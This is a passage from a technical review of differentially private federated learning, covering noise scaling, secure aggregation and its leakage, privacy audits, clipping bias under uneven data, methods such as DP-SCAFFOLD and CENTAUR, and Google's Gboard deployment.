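The noise is a tenth of the update's maximum possible length with 10,000 phones, and 100 times that length with ten hospitals.

Training can work even when the noise is larger than the update, because the noise points in a new random direction each round while the useful parts of the updates add up. After T rounds, the total noise grows by a factor of √T and the useful part by up to T. But with ten hospitals, the total update would take 10,000 rounds to match the total noise, even if every update pointed in the same direction.

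The hospitals would use up their privacy budget long before that. A consortium of ten is too small to sample a small fraction of its members, so every hospital takes part in every round. With a noise multiplier of z = 1, just 100 rounds give an ε of about 92 at δ = 0.00001. Lowering ε to 8 would take z = 6 and noise of length 600.

Training fewer weights reduces the total noise, but not enough. If the hospitals trained only the last layer of ResNet-18, the norm of the noise at z = 1 would still be about seven times the update's maximum norm.

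Client-level DP therefore works for phones but not for a small group of hospitals. With record-level DP, the number of records matters instead. Suppose each of ten hospitals uses batches of 500 records. If a trusted server added noise to the combined 5,000 gradients, the noise in their average would have length 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. If each hospital adds its own noise, its average gradient carries noise of length 1,000/500 = 2, and averaging over the ten hospitals reduces this to about 0.63.

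In general, not trusting the server multiplies the noise by √M for M hospitals with equal amounts of data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Convex Optimization* (Reshef and Levy, 2025) gives a method that achieves this factor for convex problems, in which every local minimum is a global one, even when only some clients take part in each round. Earlier work had proved that no method can do better. Neural networks are not convex, so the result is only a guide for them.

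### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 3, 5 and 2, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. A and B secretly agree on the random number 41, A and C on 17, and B and C on 68. For each pair, one client adds the number and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 3 + 41 + 17 = 61.
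- B sends 5 − 41 + 68 = 32.
- C sends 2 − 17 − 68 = −83, which becomes 17.

The server adds 61, 32 and 17 to get 110 and keeps the last two digits, 10, which is the correct total of 3, 5 and 2. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing about the original value.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) builds on a protocol in which every pair of clients derives a shared secret from one client's private key and the other's public key. Both clients then expand the secret into the same long list of random-looking numbers, so they don't have to exchange a random number for each of the millions of numbers in a real update.

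Phones often disconnect partway through a round, which leaves random numbers that don't cancel. Clients therefore split their secrets into pieces and give them to other participants. Enough pieces, say seven out of ten, can rebuild a secret, but fewer reveal nothing about it. If a client drops out, the server collects enough pieces to remove the leftover random numbers. Most work on newer protocols aims to make this faster. In *DisAgg* (2026), for instance, clients split their updates among a small committee of aggregators, who add up the pieces and return only partial sums.

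Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware can also hide individual updates. With homomorphic encryption, clients send encrypted updates that the server can add without decrypting. With trusted hardware, such as Intel's SGX, the server adds the updates inside a part of the processor that the server's operator can't inspect, so clients have to trust the chip rather than the operator.

*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes secure aggregation as strictly weaker than DP but indispensable in practice, because it doesn't degrade the model and adds little computation. But the server still gets the exact sum of the clients' updates in each round, and users of the finished model can still query it. Encryption and trusted hardware also leave the sum and the finished model exposed.

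### What the total still reveals

How much the sum of client updates reveals about one client depends on how well the other clients' updates mask that client's update. In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this leakage as mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. They proved that when N clients each send one gradient, the leakage about any one client falls roughly as 1/N. The proof assumes that clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the server is honest but curious.

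They then estimated the leakage in experiments with 2 to 50 clients. For FedAvg with more than 20 clients, each round leaked less than 0.1% of the information in a client's dataset. Leakage also fell as clients were added when the data was uneven, both on CIFAR-10 split with a Dirichlet parameter as low as 1 and on handwritten characters grouped by writer. But a parameter of 1 makes the split only mildly uneven, and they did not test 0.1, which researchers often use.

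Adding DP noise made little further difference to this measure in a large federation. With 1,000 clients training a simple digit classifier, leakage was 0.046% at ε = 5,000, which is almost no noise, and 0.034% at ε = 5. The noise needed for ε = 10 reduced accuracy from over 90% to less than 50%. On this evidence, a large federation could rely on the other clients' updates to hide each client's own and skip most of the noise.

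But a leak that is small on average can still be serious. Each client in the CIFAR-10 experiment had 1,000 images, so 0.1% of its information is as much as one image contains. The measure doesn't distinguish between a round that leaks a little about every image and one that leaks everything about a single image. Elkordy and colleagues also found that leakage grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and clients in a consortium may take part in hundreds.

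Three of the same researchers later studied the worst case. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) concluded that the other clients' updates can almost never replace DP noise in practice. Those updates would have to vary at random in every direction in which one record could change the total. Their randomness comes from which records each client samples, so it can't cover more directions than there are records. Fifty clients with 1,000 images each could cover at most 50,000 directions, while ResNet-18 has 11 million weights. An update that points even slightly outside the covered directions is visible in the total.

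The total can easily expose one client's contribution in text models that change the weights for a word only when someone uses it. If only one client's messages contain the name of a rare disease, the total for that word is exactly that client's contribution. Suimon and colleagues propose a protocol that reveals each number in the total only if at least t clients contributed a nonzero value. So that contributors can be counted, clients have to tell the server which of their numbers are nonzero. Suimon and colleagues consider this a small risk, but in such a text model it would reveal which words each client used.

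Even without such gaps, the other clients hide an update less than one might expect. An attacker who suspects that a client trained on certain records can compute the update those records would produce, then measure how far the total points in that direction. If 1,000 other clients send updates of length 1 in random directions in a space with a million dimensions, together they typically contribute about 0.03 in that direction, while the suspected update contributes 1. DP noise with z = 1 would add a random amount of about 1 in every direction, which is why the noise vector has to be so long. Real updates do not point in random directions, and clients with ordinary data hide one another's updates better. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, by Ngo, Östman and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion through a formal analysis. It finds weak protection even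 in a single round, because adding other clients' updates to an update with many dimensions does not hide it well.

More rounds make it easier to separate the clients' updates. If the server has one total for A, B and C and another for A and B, and the updates have hardly changed in between, subtracting the second from the first gives C's update. *Gradient Disaggregation* does this over many rounds. It works out who contributed to which total from statistics that operators collect to monitor devices, such as how often each one takes part. *FedAttr* (2026) uses totals over chosen subsets of clients for a legitimate purpose, identifying which clients trained a language model on a particular owner's texts. It works entirely through secure aggregation, which shows how much totals can reveal about individual clients.

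A server that breaks the protocol can learn more. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can send different models to different clients and learn about one client's data however many others take part. If it gives everyone but the victim a model that produces updates of zero, the total is the victim's update. Clients can detect this by comparing the models they received, but that doesn't catch a server that sends everyone the same doctored model. The server could also fill a round with clients it controls and subtract their contributions, including their share of the noise in distributed DP. *Lotto* (2024) is a protocol that prevents such a server from rigging the choice of participants.

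### What an attack can show about ε

Some federations use secure aggregation without DP and test their models with attacks instead. *FPLIER* (2026), a method for analysing biomedical data held at several sites, uses secure aggregation and looks for settings that "appear sufficiently safe in practice". *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) acknowledges that secure aggregation doesn't limit what the released result reveals about a donor, and measures that leakage with a membership attack.

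Auditing uses the same kind of test to check a claimed ε. The auditor trains many models with a particular record and many without it, then counts how often an attack tells them apart. As with the empirical ε in the dispute over distilled data, the attack's success rates give a lower bound on the true ε. If a developer claims ε = 1 and an attack reliably finds 20% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, the true ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. The claim is then false, perhaps because of a programming mistake such as clipping the batch's gradient instead of each record's.

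An audit can't confirm a claimed ε. If the attack on a model with a claimed ε of 8 gives a lower bound of 0.5, the model may be much safer than the proof guarantees, or the attack may be weak. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, warn that we can't infer from one attack's failure how the system would withstand others.

The number of training runs also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. If the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without, and the attack is right every time, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%. The auditor can then conclude only that ε is at least about 5.8, even if the training provided no privacy.

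The result of a privacy audit also depends on what the attacker sees. DP-FedAvg's guarantee covers an observer who sees the noisy model after every round, as other clients do. An audit that attacks only the final model doesn't measure what those clients could learn, or what a server could learn from the exact sum of client updates in each round.

Cummings and colleagues suggest that audits can still help developers choose ε, because the strongest known attacks often find much less leakage than the proofs allow. Attacks that tamper with the starting model, like Feng and Tramèr's, are an exception. Secure aggregation alone provides no ε to compare with an audit, so a federation that relies on it and on attack tests has evidence only about the attacks it tested and no upper bound on leakage.

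## How uneven data raises the cost of privacy

Uneven data and differential privacy (DP) each lower a federated model's accuracy, and each worsens the other's effect. Clipping distorts the average more when clients' updates differ. Taking more local steps reduces the number of noisy rounds but lets clients' models drift further apart. The noise also hides patterns that appear in only a few clients' data.

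### Clipping pulls the model towards the majority

Suppose four clients train a shared model that is a single number, x. One client has error (x − 3)²/2, and each of the other three has error (x + 1)²/2. The total error is lowest at x = 0. If each client trains from there to its own best value, the updates are +3, −1, −1 and −1, which average to zero, so the model stays at the optimum.

Now suppose the clients clip their updates to a length of 1. They send +1, −1, −1 and −1, which average −0.5, so the server moves the model away from the optimum. The model eventually settles at x = −2/3, where three updates of −1/3 balance the clipped +1. The unusual client's error rises from 4.5 to 6.7, and each other client's error falls from 0.5 to 0.06.

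With a clipping length C of up to 3, the model settles at −1 + C/3. A length of 3 restores the optimum but requires three times as much noise as a length of 1. A very short length leaves the model near −1, where it would settle without the fourth client. *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) describes the same tradeoff, in which a larger C reduces bias but adds noise.

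*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) gives an upper bound on the bias. If m of n updates are longer than C, the squared bias is at most m/n² times the sum of their squared excess lengths. For the four clients in the example, this is 1/16 × 2² = 0.25, so the bias is at most 0.5, which equals the actual bias.

Pooled training largely avoids the bias caused by clipping. *Share Your Representation Only* (Shen, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) explains that the gradients of single examples shrink as the pooled model fits them, so clipping gradually stops mattering. When clients' data differ, gradients stay large even at the best common model, so the bias remains.

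Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, measured how much accuracy clipping lost on handwritten digits, clipping at half the average update length and adding no noise. In the uneven data, two digits made up 460 of each client's 500 examples. AlexNet, an older image network, lost 0.19 points on even data and 3.60 points on uneven data. ResNet-18 lost only 0.02 and 0.10, because its clients' updates were much more similar in length. A similar test on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence about uneven data, since by their description the "non-IID" clients held fewer images but an equal number from each class.

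Clipping can also help, because it limits how far a drifting client pulls the average. In another example, three clients have a common optimum at 0, but training each to its own best value leaves the model at 1.44, while with clipping it settles at 0.67.

### Drift, noise and clipping in one bound

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also proved a bound for FedAvg with client-level DP. Without its constants and the terms for random batches, and with a server that simply adds the average update, the squared gradient that remains after T rounds is at most of order

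F/(ηQT) + η²LQ²ζ² + Ldσ²/(ηPQ) + clipping bias.

- The first term is the ordinary cost of stopping early. F is the gap between the starting error and the best possible error, η is the clients' step size, and Q is the number of local steps per round.
- The second term is the cost of uneven data. ζ measures how far the clients' gradients differ from their average, and L limits how sharply the error curves. This term grows with the square of Q, because clients drift further in longer rounds.
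- The third term is the cost of noise. It grows with the number of weights d and the variance σ² of the noise each client adds, and it shrinks as the number of clients per round, P, increases.
- The clipping bias depends on how much the shrinking factors differ between clients. If clipping shortened every update by the same factor, the average would keep its direction. In the four-client example, the factors at the optimum are 1/3 for the unusual client and 1 for the others.

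If the clipping length and the noise stay the same, going from one local step to ten cuts the noise term to a tenth and multiplies the drift term by 100. The noise term may fall by less than this, because longer local training also produces longer updates. In a simplified version of the bound, where the clipping length grows in proportion to the number of local steps Q, the first and third terms depend only on the total number of steps, QT. Doing the same steps in fewer rounds then has no privacy benefit and only adds drift. Real updates probably grow more slowly than that because successive steps partly cancel, so some of the reduction in the noise term should remain.

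The choice of network also matters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained four networks on digits divided unevenly among 1,920 clients, 80 of which took part in each round.

| Network | Weights | Points lost to clipping | Further points lost to noise | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 159,000 | 1.84 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| AlexNet | 3.3 million | 1.47 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 0.35 | 1.62 | 1.5 |
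| ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | −0.15 | 3.76 | 5 |

ResNet-18 lost no performance from clipping but lost the most from noise, even with a looser ε. These results suggest choosing a network with enough structure to keep the clients' updates similar, but without too many weights or layers.

### What only a few clients know

The bound describes the average client, and the loss can be much worse for knowledge that few clients have. Suppose a million phones take part, 1,000 in each round, with a noise multiplier of 1, and ten of them hold all the examples of a rare class. Over 1,000 rounds, those ten phones take part about ten times in total, so they add at most about 10C to the model in the direction that would teach it the class, while the noise in that direction grows to about 32C. If 100,000 phones held the class, they could add up to about 100,000C, and the noise would be negligible. This training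 has ε = 1.28 by the accounting of McMahan, Ramage and colleagues.

Client-level DP, by definition, limits how much any algorithm can learn from a single client. Suppose only one client has seen a certain disease, and training without that client has a 1% chance of producing a model that recognises it. With ε = 1, adding the client can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. If three clients have seen the disease, the limit is about 20%. A model that reliably learned the disease from one client would reveal that the client took part, which is what client-level DP is meant to prevent.

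Record-level DP is less restrictive here. It limits the influence of each record separately, so a hospital with 200 cases can help the model learn the disease while protecting each patient.

### Whether unusual clients leak more

DP gives every client the same ε, but that ε is an upper limit on privacy loss, and clients with short updates lose less. Once the four-client example settles, the unusual client sends an update of the maximum length, 1, and each of the others sends one a third as long. With a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 0.00001, one round has an ε of about 4.4 for the unusual client and about 1.3 for the others.

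Without DP, overfitting could expose clients with unusual data more than others. *FinP* (2025) argues that a client's model can memorise its own uneven data instead of learning general features, which makes membership inference easier and leaves "stark disparities in privacy risk". It proposes that the server adjust the weight of each client's update according to that client's estimated risk, and that the most exposed clients train in a way that discourages memorising.

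The evidence is clearest for class mixes. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026), 120 simulated clients each held 300 traffic-sign images from one to four classes. A malicious server trained a classifier to guess each client's most common class from the changes in that client's model. The classifier guessed best for clients with the fewest classes, on both a German and a Belgian set of signs. The server had an advantage because it trained the classifier on clients whose most common class it already knew.

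The evidence is mixed on whether uneven data makes membership inference easier. *PQFed* (2025) reports that attacks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST succeeded about equally against every client, especially at ε of 10 or less. However, noise that defeats the attack on every client also removes the differences between clients, and an average over a client's records can hide a few exposed ones. In Shi and colleagues' attacks on federated distillation, the share of members identified fell as the data became more uneven.

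El Mestari, Zuziak and colleagues (2025), in *Can Contributing More Put You at a Higher Leakage Risk?*, looked for a link between membership inference and a client's Shapley value, which is the average gain in accuracy from adding that client to each possible group of the others. They used four image datasets, three ways of dividing each, and five or eight clients. Without DP, the correlation was statistically significant in 45 of 78 tests. They had required significance in 95% of the tests, so they concluded there was no consistent link.

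That threshold is very strict, but the correlations also differed in sign, ranging from −0.65 for one client to +0.68 for another on the most uneven division of MNIST. More importantly, each test measured only whether one client's leakage rose with its contribution from round to round. None compared unusual clients with ordinary ones, and a client can contribute a lot because its data is typical. The study is therefore weak evidence that unusual clients are safe.

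### Correcting drift with noisy gradients

SCAFFOLD computes its drift corrections from the clients' gradients, so a private version has to do this without revealing more about the data. Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut (2021), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, do this in DP-SCAFFOLD:

1. At each local step, a client clips the gradient of each record, averages the results and adds Gaussian noise.
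2. It subtracts its own correction, adds the average correction that the server keeps, and takes the step.
3. At the end of the round, its new correction is the average of the noisy gradients it has just used.
4. It sends the server the changes in its model and its correction.

The correction uses only gradients that already contain noise, so by the post-processing property it has no extra privacy cost. Noble and colleagues proved a bound for DP-FedAvg with a term for the clients' disagreement, and one for DP-SCAFFOLD without it. Both bounds contain the same noise term, of order

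C√d/(εN),

where N is the number of records in the whole federation, leaving out logarithms and the distance from the starting point to the optimum.

Drift correction therefore removes one of the two problems and leaves the other unchanged. The proof also assumes that the clipping threshold C is at least the length of every record's gradient, so clipping never happens. Uneven data makes gradients longer, which requires a larger C and so still increases the noise term.

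In tests on uneven data, DP-SCAFFOLD clearly did better than DP-FedAvg, with ε = 11.4 on handwritten characters and ε = 7.2 on MNIST. On synthetic data, its lead grew with the number of local steps. Another experiment used very uneven synthetic data with ten classes, keeping ε at 3 while varying the number of local steps.

| Local steps per round | Rounds allowed at ε = 3 | DP-SCAFFOLD accuracy (%) |
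|---|---|---|
| 1 | 542 | 27.41 |
| 5 | 488 | 45.53 |
| 10 | 428 | 43.52 |
| 20 | 324 | 42.51 |
| 40 | 72 | 21.80 |

Taking a few local steps helped a lot, but taking 40 used up the privacy budget after 72 rounds. The privacy accounting may be part of the reason. With one local step, making the noise 16 times stronger allowed only four more rounds, which suggests that the calculated ε depended mostly on something other than the noise. A tighter accountant might allow many more rounds.

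These values of ε also apply only to outsiders who see the global model. The server has a larger ε because it sees each client's update and knows who took part. Noble and colleagues' approximate formula multiplies ε by √(M/l), where M is the number of clients and l is the fraction of them that takes part in each round. With 100 clients and 5% per round, ε = 3 becomes roughly 130, which gives no meaningful protection from the server.

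### Sharing the features and keeping the classifier

Clients with different classes disagree mainly in the last layer, so in Shen and colleagues' method, CENTAUR, they never share it:

1. The server sends out the layers that compute the features.
2. Each client fits its own last layer to its own data, using those features.
3. It then holds the last layer fixed, trains the feature layers, and sends the change in them.
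4. The server clips the changes, averages them and adds noise, which gives client-level DP if clients trust the server or use cryptography instead.

Once each client has a last layer that suits its own data, the clients' updates to the shared layers conflict less. Updates near the optimum become small, so clipping them to a small norm does little harm.

Shen and colleagues proved a gain for a simplified case in which the features and the classifiers are both linear. The best earlier method needed error times ε to be at least of order d^1.5/n, where d is here the number of input values and n the number of clients. Their method lowers this to d/n, which is smaller by a factor of √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. But the theorem also requires ε itself to be at least of order d/n. Ignoring constants, that is about 3 for 1,000 clients with CIFAR-10 images, so the theorem doesn't cover their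 experiments at ε = 1.

Those experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. They compared CENTAUR with DP-FedAvg followed by fitting each client's last layer without noise, and with clients that trained alone without noise.

| Dataset, clients, classes per client | Training alone (%) | DP-FedAvg, then own last layer (%) | CENTAUR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500, 5 | 50.03 | 46.17 | 53.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000, 2 | 74.06 | 57.02 | 76.23 |
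| CIFAR-10, 1,000, 5 | 44.60 | 37.15 | 49.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 1,000, 5 | 39.20 | 22.17 | 44.54 |
| Handwritten characters, 2,000, 5 | 90.67 | 86.85 | 92.79 |

DP-FedAvg did worse than training alone in every row, so clients would have had no reason to join. CENTAUR beat training alone by two to five points. These scores must measure each client on its own few classes, since a model trained on two of ten classes could not reach 74% on all of them. CENTAUR helps a client with only cat and dog images tell them apart better, but the client still can't recognise a truck.

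### How much a hospital should rely on the others

A small consortium can also give each hospital its own model and pull that model partway towards the average of all the models. Collaboration averages out the noise but brings in the differences between the hospitals' data. A simple example shows how these two effects balance.

Suppose each of ten hospitals estimates one number, such as the best dose of a drug for its own patients. The true values differ between hospitals with variance 1, and DP noise gives each hospital's estimate an error with variance v. A hospital that uses its own estimate has an expected squared error of v. If it uses the average of all ten, its expected squared error is v/10 from the noise plus 0.9 from the differences between hospitals. The best mix of the two gives weight 1/(1 + v) to the hospital's own estimate and the rest to the average.

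| Noise variance v | Error, own estimate | Error, average of ten | Error, best mix | How far the mix moves towards the hospital's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 20% |

The average is better than the hospital's own estimate only when the noise variance exceeds the variance between hospitals. Stricter privacy adds noise, so it gives hospitals more reason to collaborate. The mix of the two is better than either one at every noise level. But to choose the right mix, the hospitals need to know how much they differ, and estimating that from patients' data uses some of the privacy budget.

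*Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Aldaghri, Mahdavifar and Beirami, 2021) analyses a related case in which a client can use its own data without noise. Without DP, clients with the same kind of data should all use the same global model, but with DP each should have its own, because the information it gets from other clients is noisy.

FedHDP lets some clients opt out of differential privacy (DP) and gives their updates more weight. When 5% of clients opted out, accuracy was up to 9.27% higher than with DP-FedAvg. Clients who kept DP had local models up to 3.49% less accurate on average than those who opted out, which puts some pressure on people to opt out.

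### Adaptive clipping and weighting

Recent methods adjust the clipping length or the clients' weights during training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework*, set each round's clipping length to the median length of the previous round's updates, but never below a fixed minimum. They report that their method was more accurate than the ones they compared it with on three image datasets at ε = 8.

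Setting the clipping limit to the median update length does not remove clipping bias and can make it worse. The four clients' updates have lengths 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the median is 1, the same limit that caused the bias. As the model moves towards the majority, their updates shrink, and so does the median. This steadily reduces the unusual client's influence, and without a minimum limit the model would end at −1, the majority's optimum. The effect may be milder in Wang and colleagues' method, which applies the limit to gradients during local training.

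The server also gives more weight to clients whose models score well on local validation data and whose updates are short. If all four clients had the same validation score of 0.5, this rule would initially give the unusual client about 19% of the weight instead of 25%. The rule is meant to suppress updates that are mostly noise, but a client with rare data also sends long updates, so it loses influence too. Clients send their validation scores without noise, so ε doesn't cover them.

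Xu and colleagues' method, which selects clients with looser privacy limits more often, raised accuracy by up to 40% on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Clients with strict limits also need less noise, because they take part less often. But the method changes the training objective. If the unusual client in the four-client example took part half as often as the others, the optimum would move from 0 to −0.43. Unusual data and strict privacy limits are likely to occur together in practice. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the client who asks for strict privacy has a sensitive medical condition, so the person with the rarest data may have the least influence on the model.

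### Fixes that need to see a single client

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server can't use any remedy that requires comparing clients. It can't find the median length of the updates, give less weight to the riskiest client, or discard outliers. It also can't cluster clients by grouping those with similar updates and training a separate model for each group.

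Some of these remedies still work if clients do part of the computation. Aldaghri and colleagues describe a version of DP-FedAvg in which each client reports only whether its update exceeded the clipping length. The server needs only the total of these yes-or-no answers, which secure aggregation can provide, to decide whether to raise or lower the length. Each client can also compute its own weight, apply it to its update before clipping, and send the weight to be summed too. The server then has to trust clients to compute their weights honestly.

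Clustering can work in a similar way. The server sends out ten models, and each client trains the one that fits its data best and sends zeros for the rest. The server then gets one total per group and doesn't learn who is in which group. But this takes ten times the traffic, and DP adds more noise to each group's average. If 1,000 clients split evenly into ten groups, each average covers only 100 clients, so its noise is ten times stronger than in an average over all 1,000.

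DP-SCAFFOLD and CENTAUR avoid the problem because the server only ever needs sums.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

Some researchers argue that losing accuracy is unavoidable. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, prove that for an honest-but-curious server,

C₁ ≤ ε_p + C₂ · ε_u.

Here ε_p is the privacy leakage, ε_u is the loss in accuracy or another measure of usefulness, and C₁ is what the server would learn without any protection. The quantity ε_p has nothing to do with the ε of differential privacy. It measures how far the server's beliefs about a client's data move when it sees the client's protected update, from 0 for no change to about 0.83. The argument has four steps:

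1. Seeing an unprotected update would move the server's beliefs by C₁, and seeing the protected one moves them by ε_p. By the triangle inequality, the two resulting beliefs are at least C₁ − ε_p apart.
2. The beliefs can differ only if the protection changed what the client sent. The size of that change therefore has a minimum, which depends on ξ, the largest amount by which an update could shift the server's belief about any possible dataset.
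3. Zhang, Gu and colleagues assume that changing the global model makes it worse. Specifically, the chance that the protected model comes within Δ of the best possible accuracy is at most half the distance between the distributions of the protected and unprotected models, for some Δ above zero.
4. The minimum change from step 2 therefore implies a minimum loss of accuracy.

The first two steps are sound, and they show that a client has to change what it sends to reduce the leak. The conclusion about accuracy comes from the third step, which assumes much of what the theorem is meant to prove. The assumption is also odd when the protection is weak. If the protection changes the model's distribution by only 2%, the assumption requires the chance of coming within Δ of the best accuracy to be at most 1%, so Δ must be so small that hardly any training run, protected or not, gets that close. A follow-up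 paper, *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022), explains that the assumption excludes cases where most of the possible models are nearly optimal.

C₂, which sets the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, also varies from one protection to another. It equals γ(e^(2ξ) − 1)/(4Δ), where γ compares the change in the clients' updates with the change in the global model, and both γ and Δ depend on the protection. Suppose C₁ is 0.4 and two protections both reduce the leakage to 0.1. If C₂ is 1 for the first protection, that protection must lose at least 0.3 in accuracy. If C₂ is 100 for the second, its minimum loss is only 0.003. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a protection that loses almost no accuracy.

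Because of the exponential, the bound is weakest when the privacy risk is greatest. If one update could change the probability the server assigns to some dataset by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, then e^(2ξ) is about 22,000. Even if the rest of C₂ is equal to 1, the minimum loss the theorem guarantees is then no more than 0.00004. An unprotected gradient that reveals a training image exactly would make ξ far larger.

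Cryptography is a counterexample to the general claim. Secure aggregation changes every message completely but leaves the total the same, so the model loses no accuracy. Zhang, Gu and colleagues themselves prove this for secret sharing, and concede that it has no continuous trade-off between privacy and usefulness. They find a loss for homomorphic encryption, but only because they measure accuracy for a server that can't decrypt the model. Clients that hold the key can decrypt it and use it normally. These methods mainly add computation and traffic. The follow-up theorem includes efficiency as a third quantity, but is claimed only for "certain scenarios".

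The theorem also contains no measure of how the clients' data differ. Its leakage is an average over clients, so a federation of ten hospitals could have a low ε_p even if one hospital with unusual patients were almost fully exposed.

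## What deployed systems do

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, is the best-documented deployment of federated learning with differential privacy (DP). It uses small language models on the phone to suggest the next word, complete phrases and correct typing, and Google trains these models on what people type. Apple and a group of international banks have also published accounts of their systems, but with far fewer numbers.

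### How Google trains its keyboard models

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights each. Google trains a separate model for each combination of language and country. It pre-trains each model on C4, a public collection of web pages, then trains it on phones with a version of DP-FedAvg, using at least 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. Google correlates the noise across rounds because it can't choose phones at random. After a phone takes part, a timer keeps it out of training for two to six days.

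Pre-training shortened a British English model's training by about 1,000 rounds. To choose the noise level, Google first trained with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54, then raised both numbers thirteenfold. The noise in the average and the final accuracy stayed the same, but the larger multiplier gave much stronger privacy.

Google also tried adjusting the clipping length to match the median length of the updates. The German model learned nothing in its first 1,000 rounds with that method. A fixed length worked as well or slightly better elsewhere, so Google used a fixed length for the models it launched.

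In live tests, the private models did about as well as the neural networks Google had trained without DP. For US English, users picked suggestions 0.39% less often with the private model, and accuracy was 0.11% higher. These tests compared finished models, so they don't show how much the noise hurt performance and how much pre-training helped.

### How strong the published guarantees are

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than 30 on-device language models with differential privacy by February 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Google's first model with a formal guarantee, a 2022 model for Spanish in Spain, had ε = 8.9. Xu and Zhang call ε = 10 reasonable for machine learning and ε = 1 strong.

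As with FedKT-CSD, the published strength of the Gaussian noise gives a tighter limit on attacks than ε does. Google reports this strength as ρ = μ²/2, where μ is the largest effect one client can have divided by the standard deviation of the noise. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most a fraction Φ(μ − 2.33) of members. The 2022 Spanish model had ρ = 0.81, so μ was 1.27 and the limit was about 15%.

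The table applies the same formula to four other models. The ε for Brazil in 2023 is also a conversion from ρ.

| Next-word model | Phones per round | Rounds | Most rounds one phone joined | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Most members an attack could find (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal, 2023 | 6,500 | 530 | 8 | 13.69 | 35 |
| Portuguese, Brazil, 2023 | 6,500 | 3,600 | 3 | 6.2 | 8 |
| English, United States, 2023 | 6,500 | 1,360 | 2 | 4.49 | 5 |
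| Portuguese, Brazil, 2024 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.994 | 2 |

Population size explains most of these differences. Google estimated that 830,000 phones were available in Portugal and 16.6 million in Brazil. With 6,500 phones per round, training in Portugal goes through the whole population in 128 rounds, so over 530 rounds some phones have to take part at least five times. The 2024 model for Brazil also used a better way of correlating the noise, which on its own lowered ε from 5.37 to 3.42 in Spain.

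Training one model per country probably makes the data in each federation less uneven, but smaller federations make it harder to protect each phone's privacy. For Latin American Spanish, Google pooled phones from several countries and reached a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.994. It launched that model in only five countries, although it reports that the model improved typing in many.

Google's ε doesn't cover everything:

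- The server adds the noise, so the guarantee doesn't protect users from Google. By early 2024 Google used secure aggregation for only two models, because it slows training.
- It protects a phone, so a person who types on two phones has less protection.
- It leaves out the tuning of the training settings and the live tests that Google uses to choose the final model.

The exposure to the server matters because model updates can reveal what a user typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, recovered the words a user typed, and largely their order, from updates to Gboard's next-word model. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did not prevent the attack.

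### Text written by language models

Google later replaced the web pages in the pre-training stage with text that looks more like phone messages. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how they made this text without using anything users had typed. They used PaLM 2, a large Google language model, to select the web passages that people might discuss on their phones, keeping 17% of C4. PaLM 2 also turned some of those passages into chats and generated conversations for people of different ages, at different times and in different apps.

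Before any private training, a model pre-trained on this mixture correctly predicted 14.5% of US users' next words, compared with 11.8% for one pre-trained on C4. In India, accuracy was 5.3% with the mixture and 4.4% with C4. During private training, the US model needed about 600 rounds instead of 1,100 to reach 17% accuracy, which would allow a lower ε for the same accuracy.

The advantage mostly disappeared once both models had trained on users' phones for the same number of rounds. In the final US test, at ε = 6.55, users changed 0.64% fewer words with the new model. In India, at ε = 5.95, the reduction was only 0.05%. Conversations alone were a worse starting point for India than ordinary web pages, so the chats PaLM 2 wrote may have resembled American messages more than Indian ones. Synthetic text can therefore favour the users whose writing the language model imitates best.

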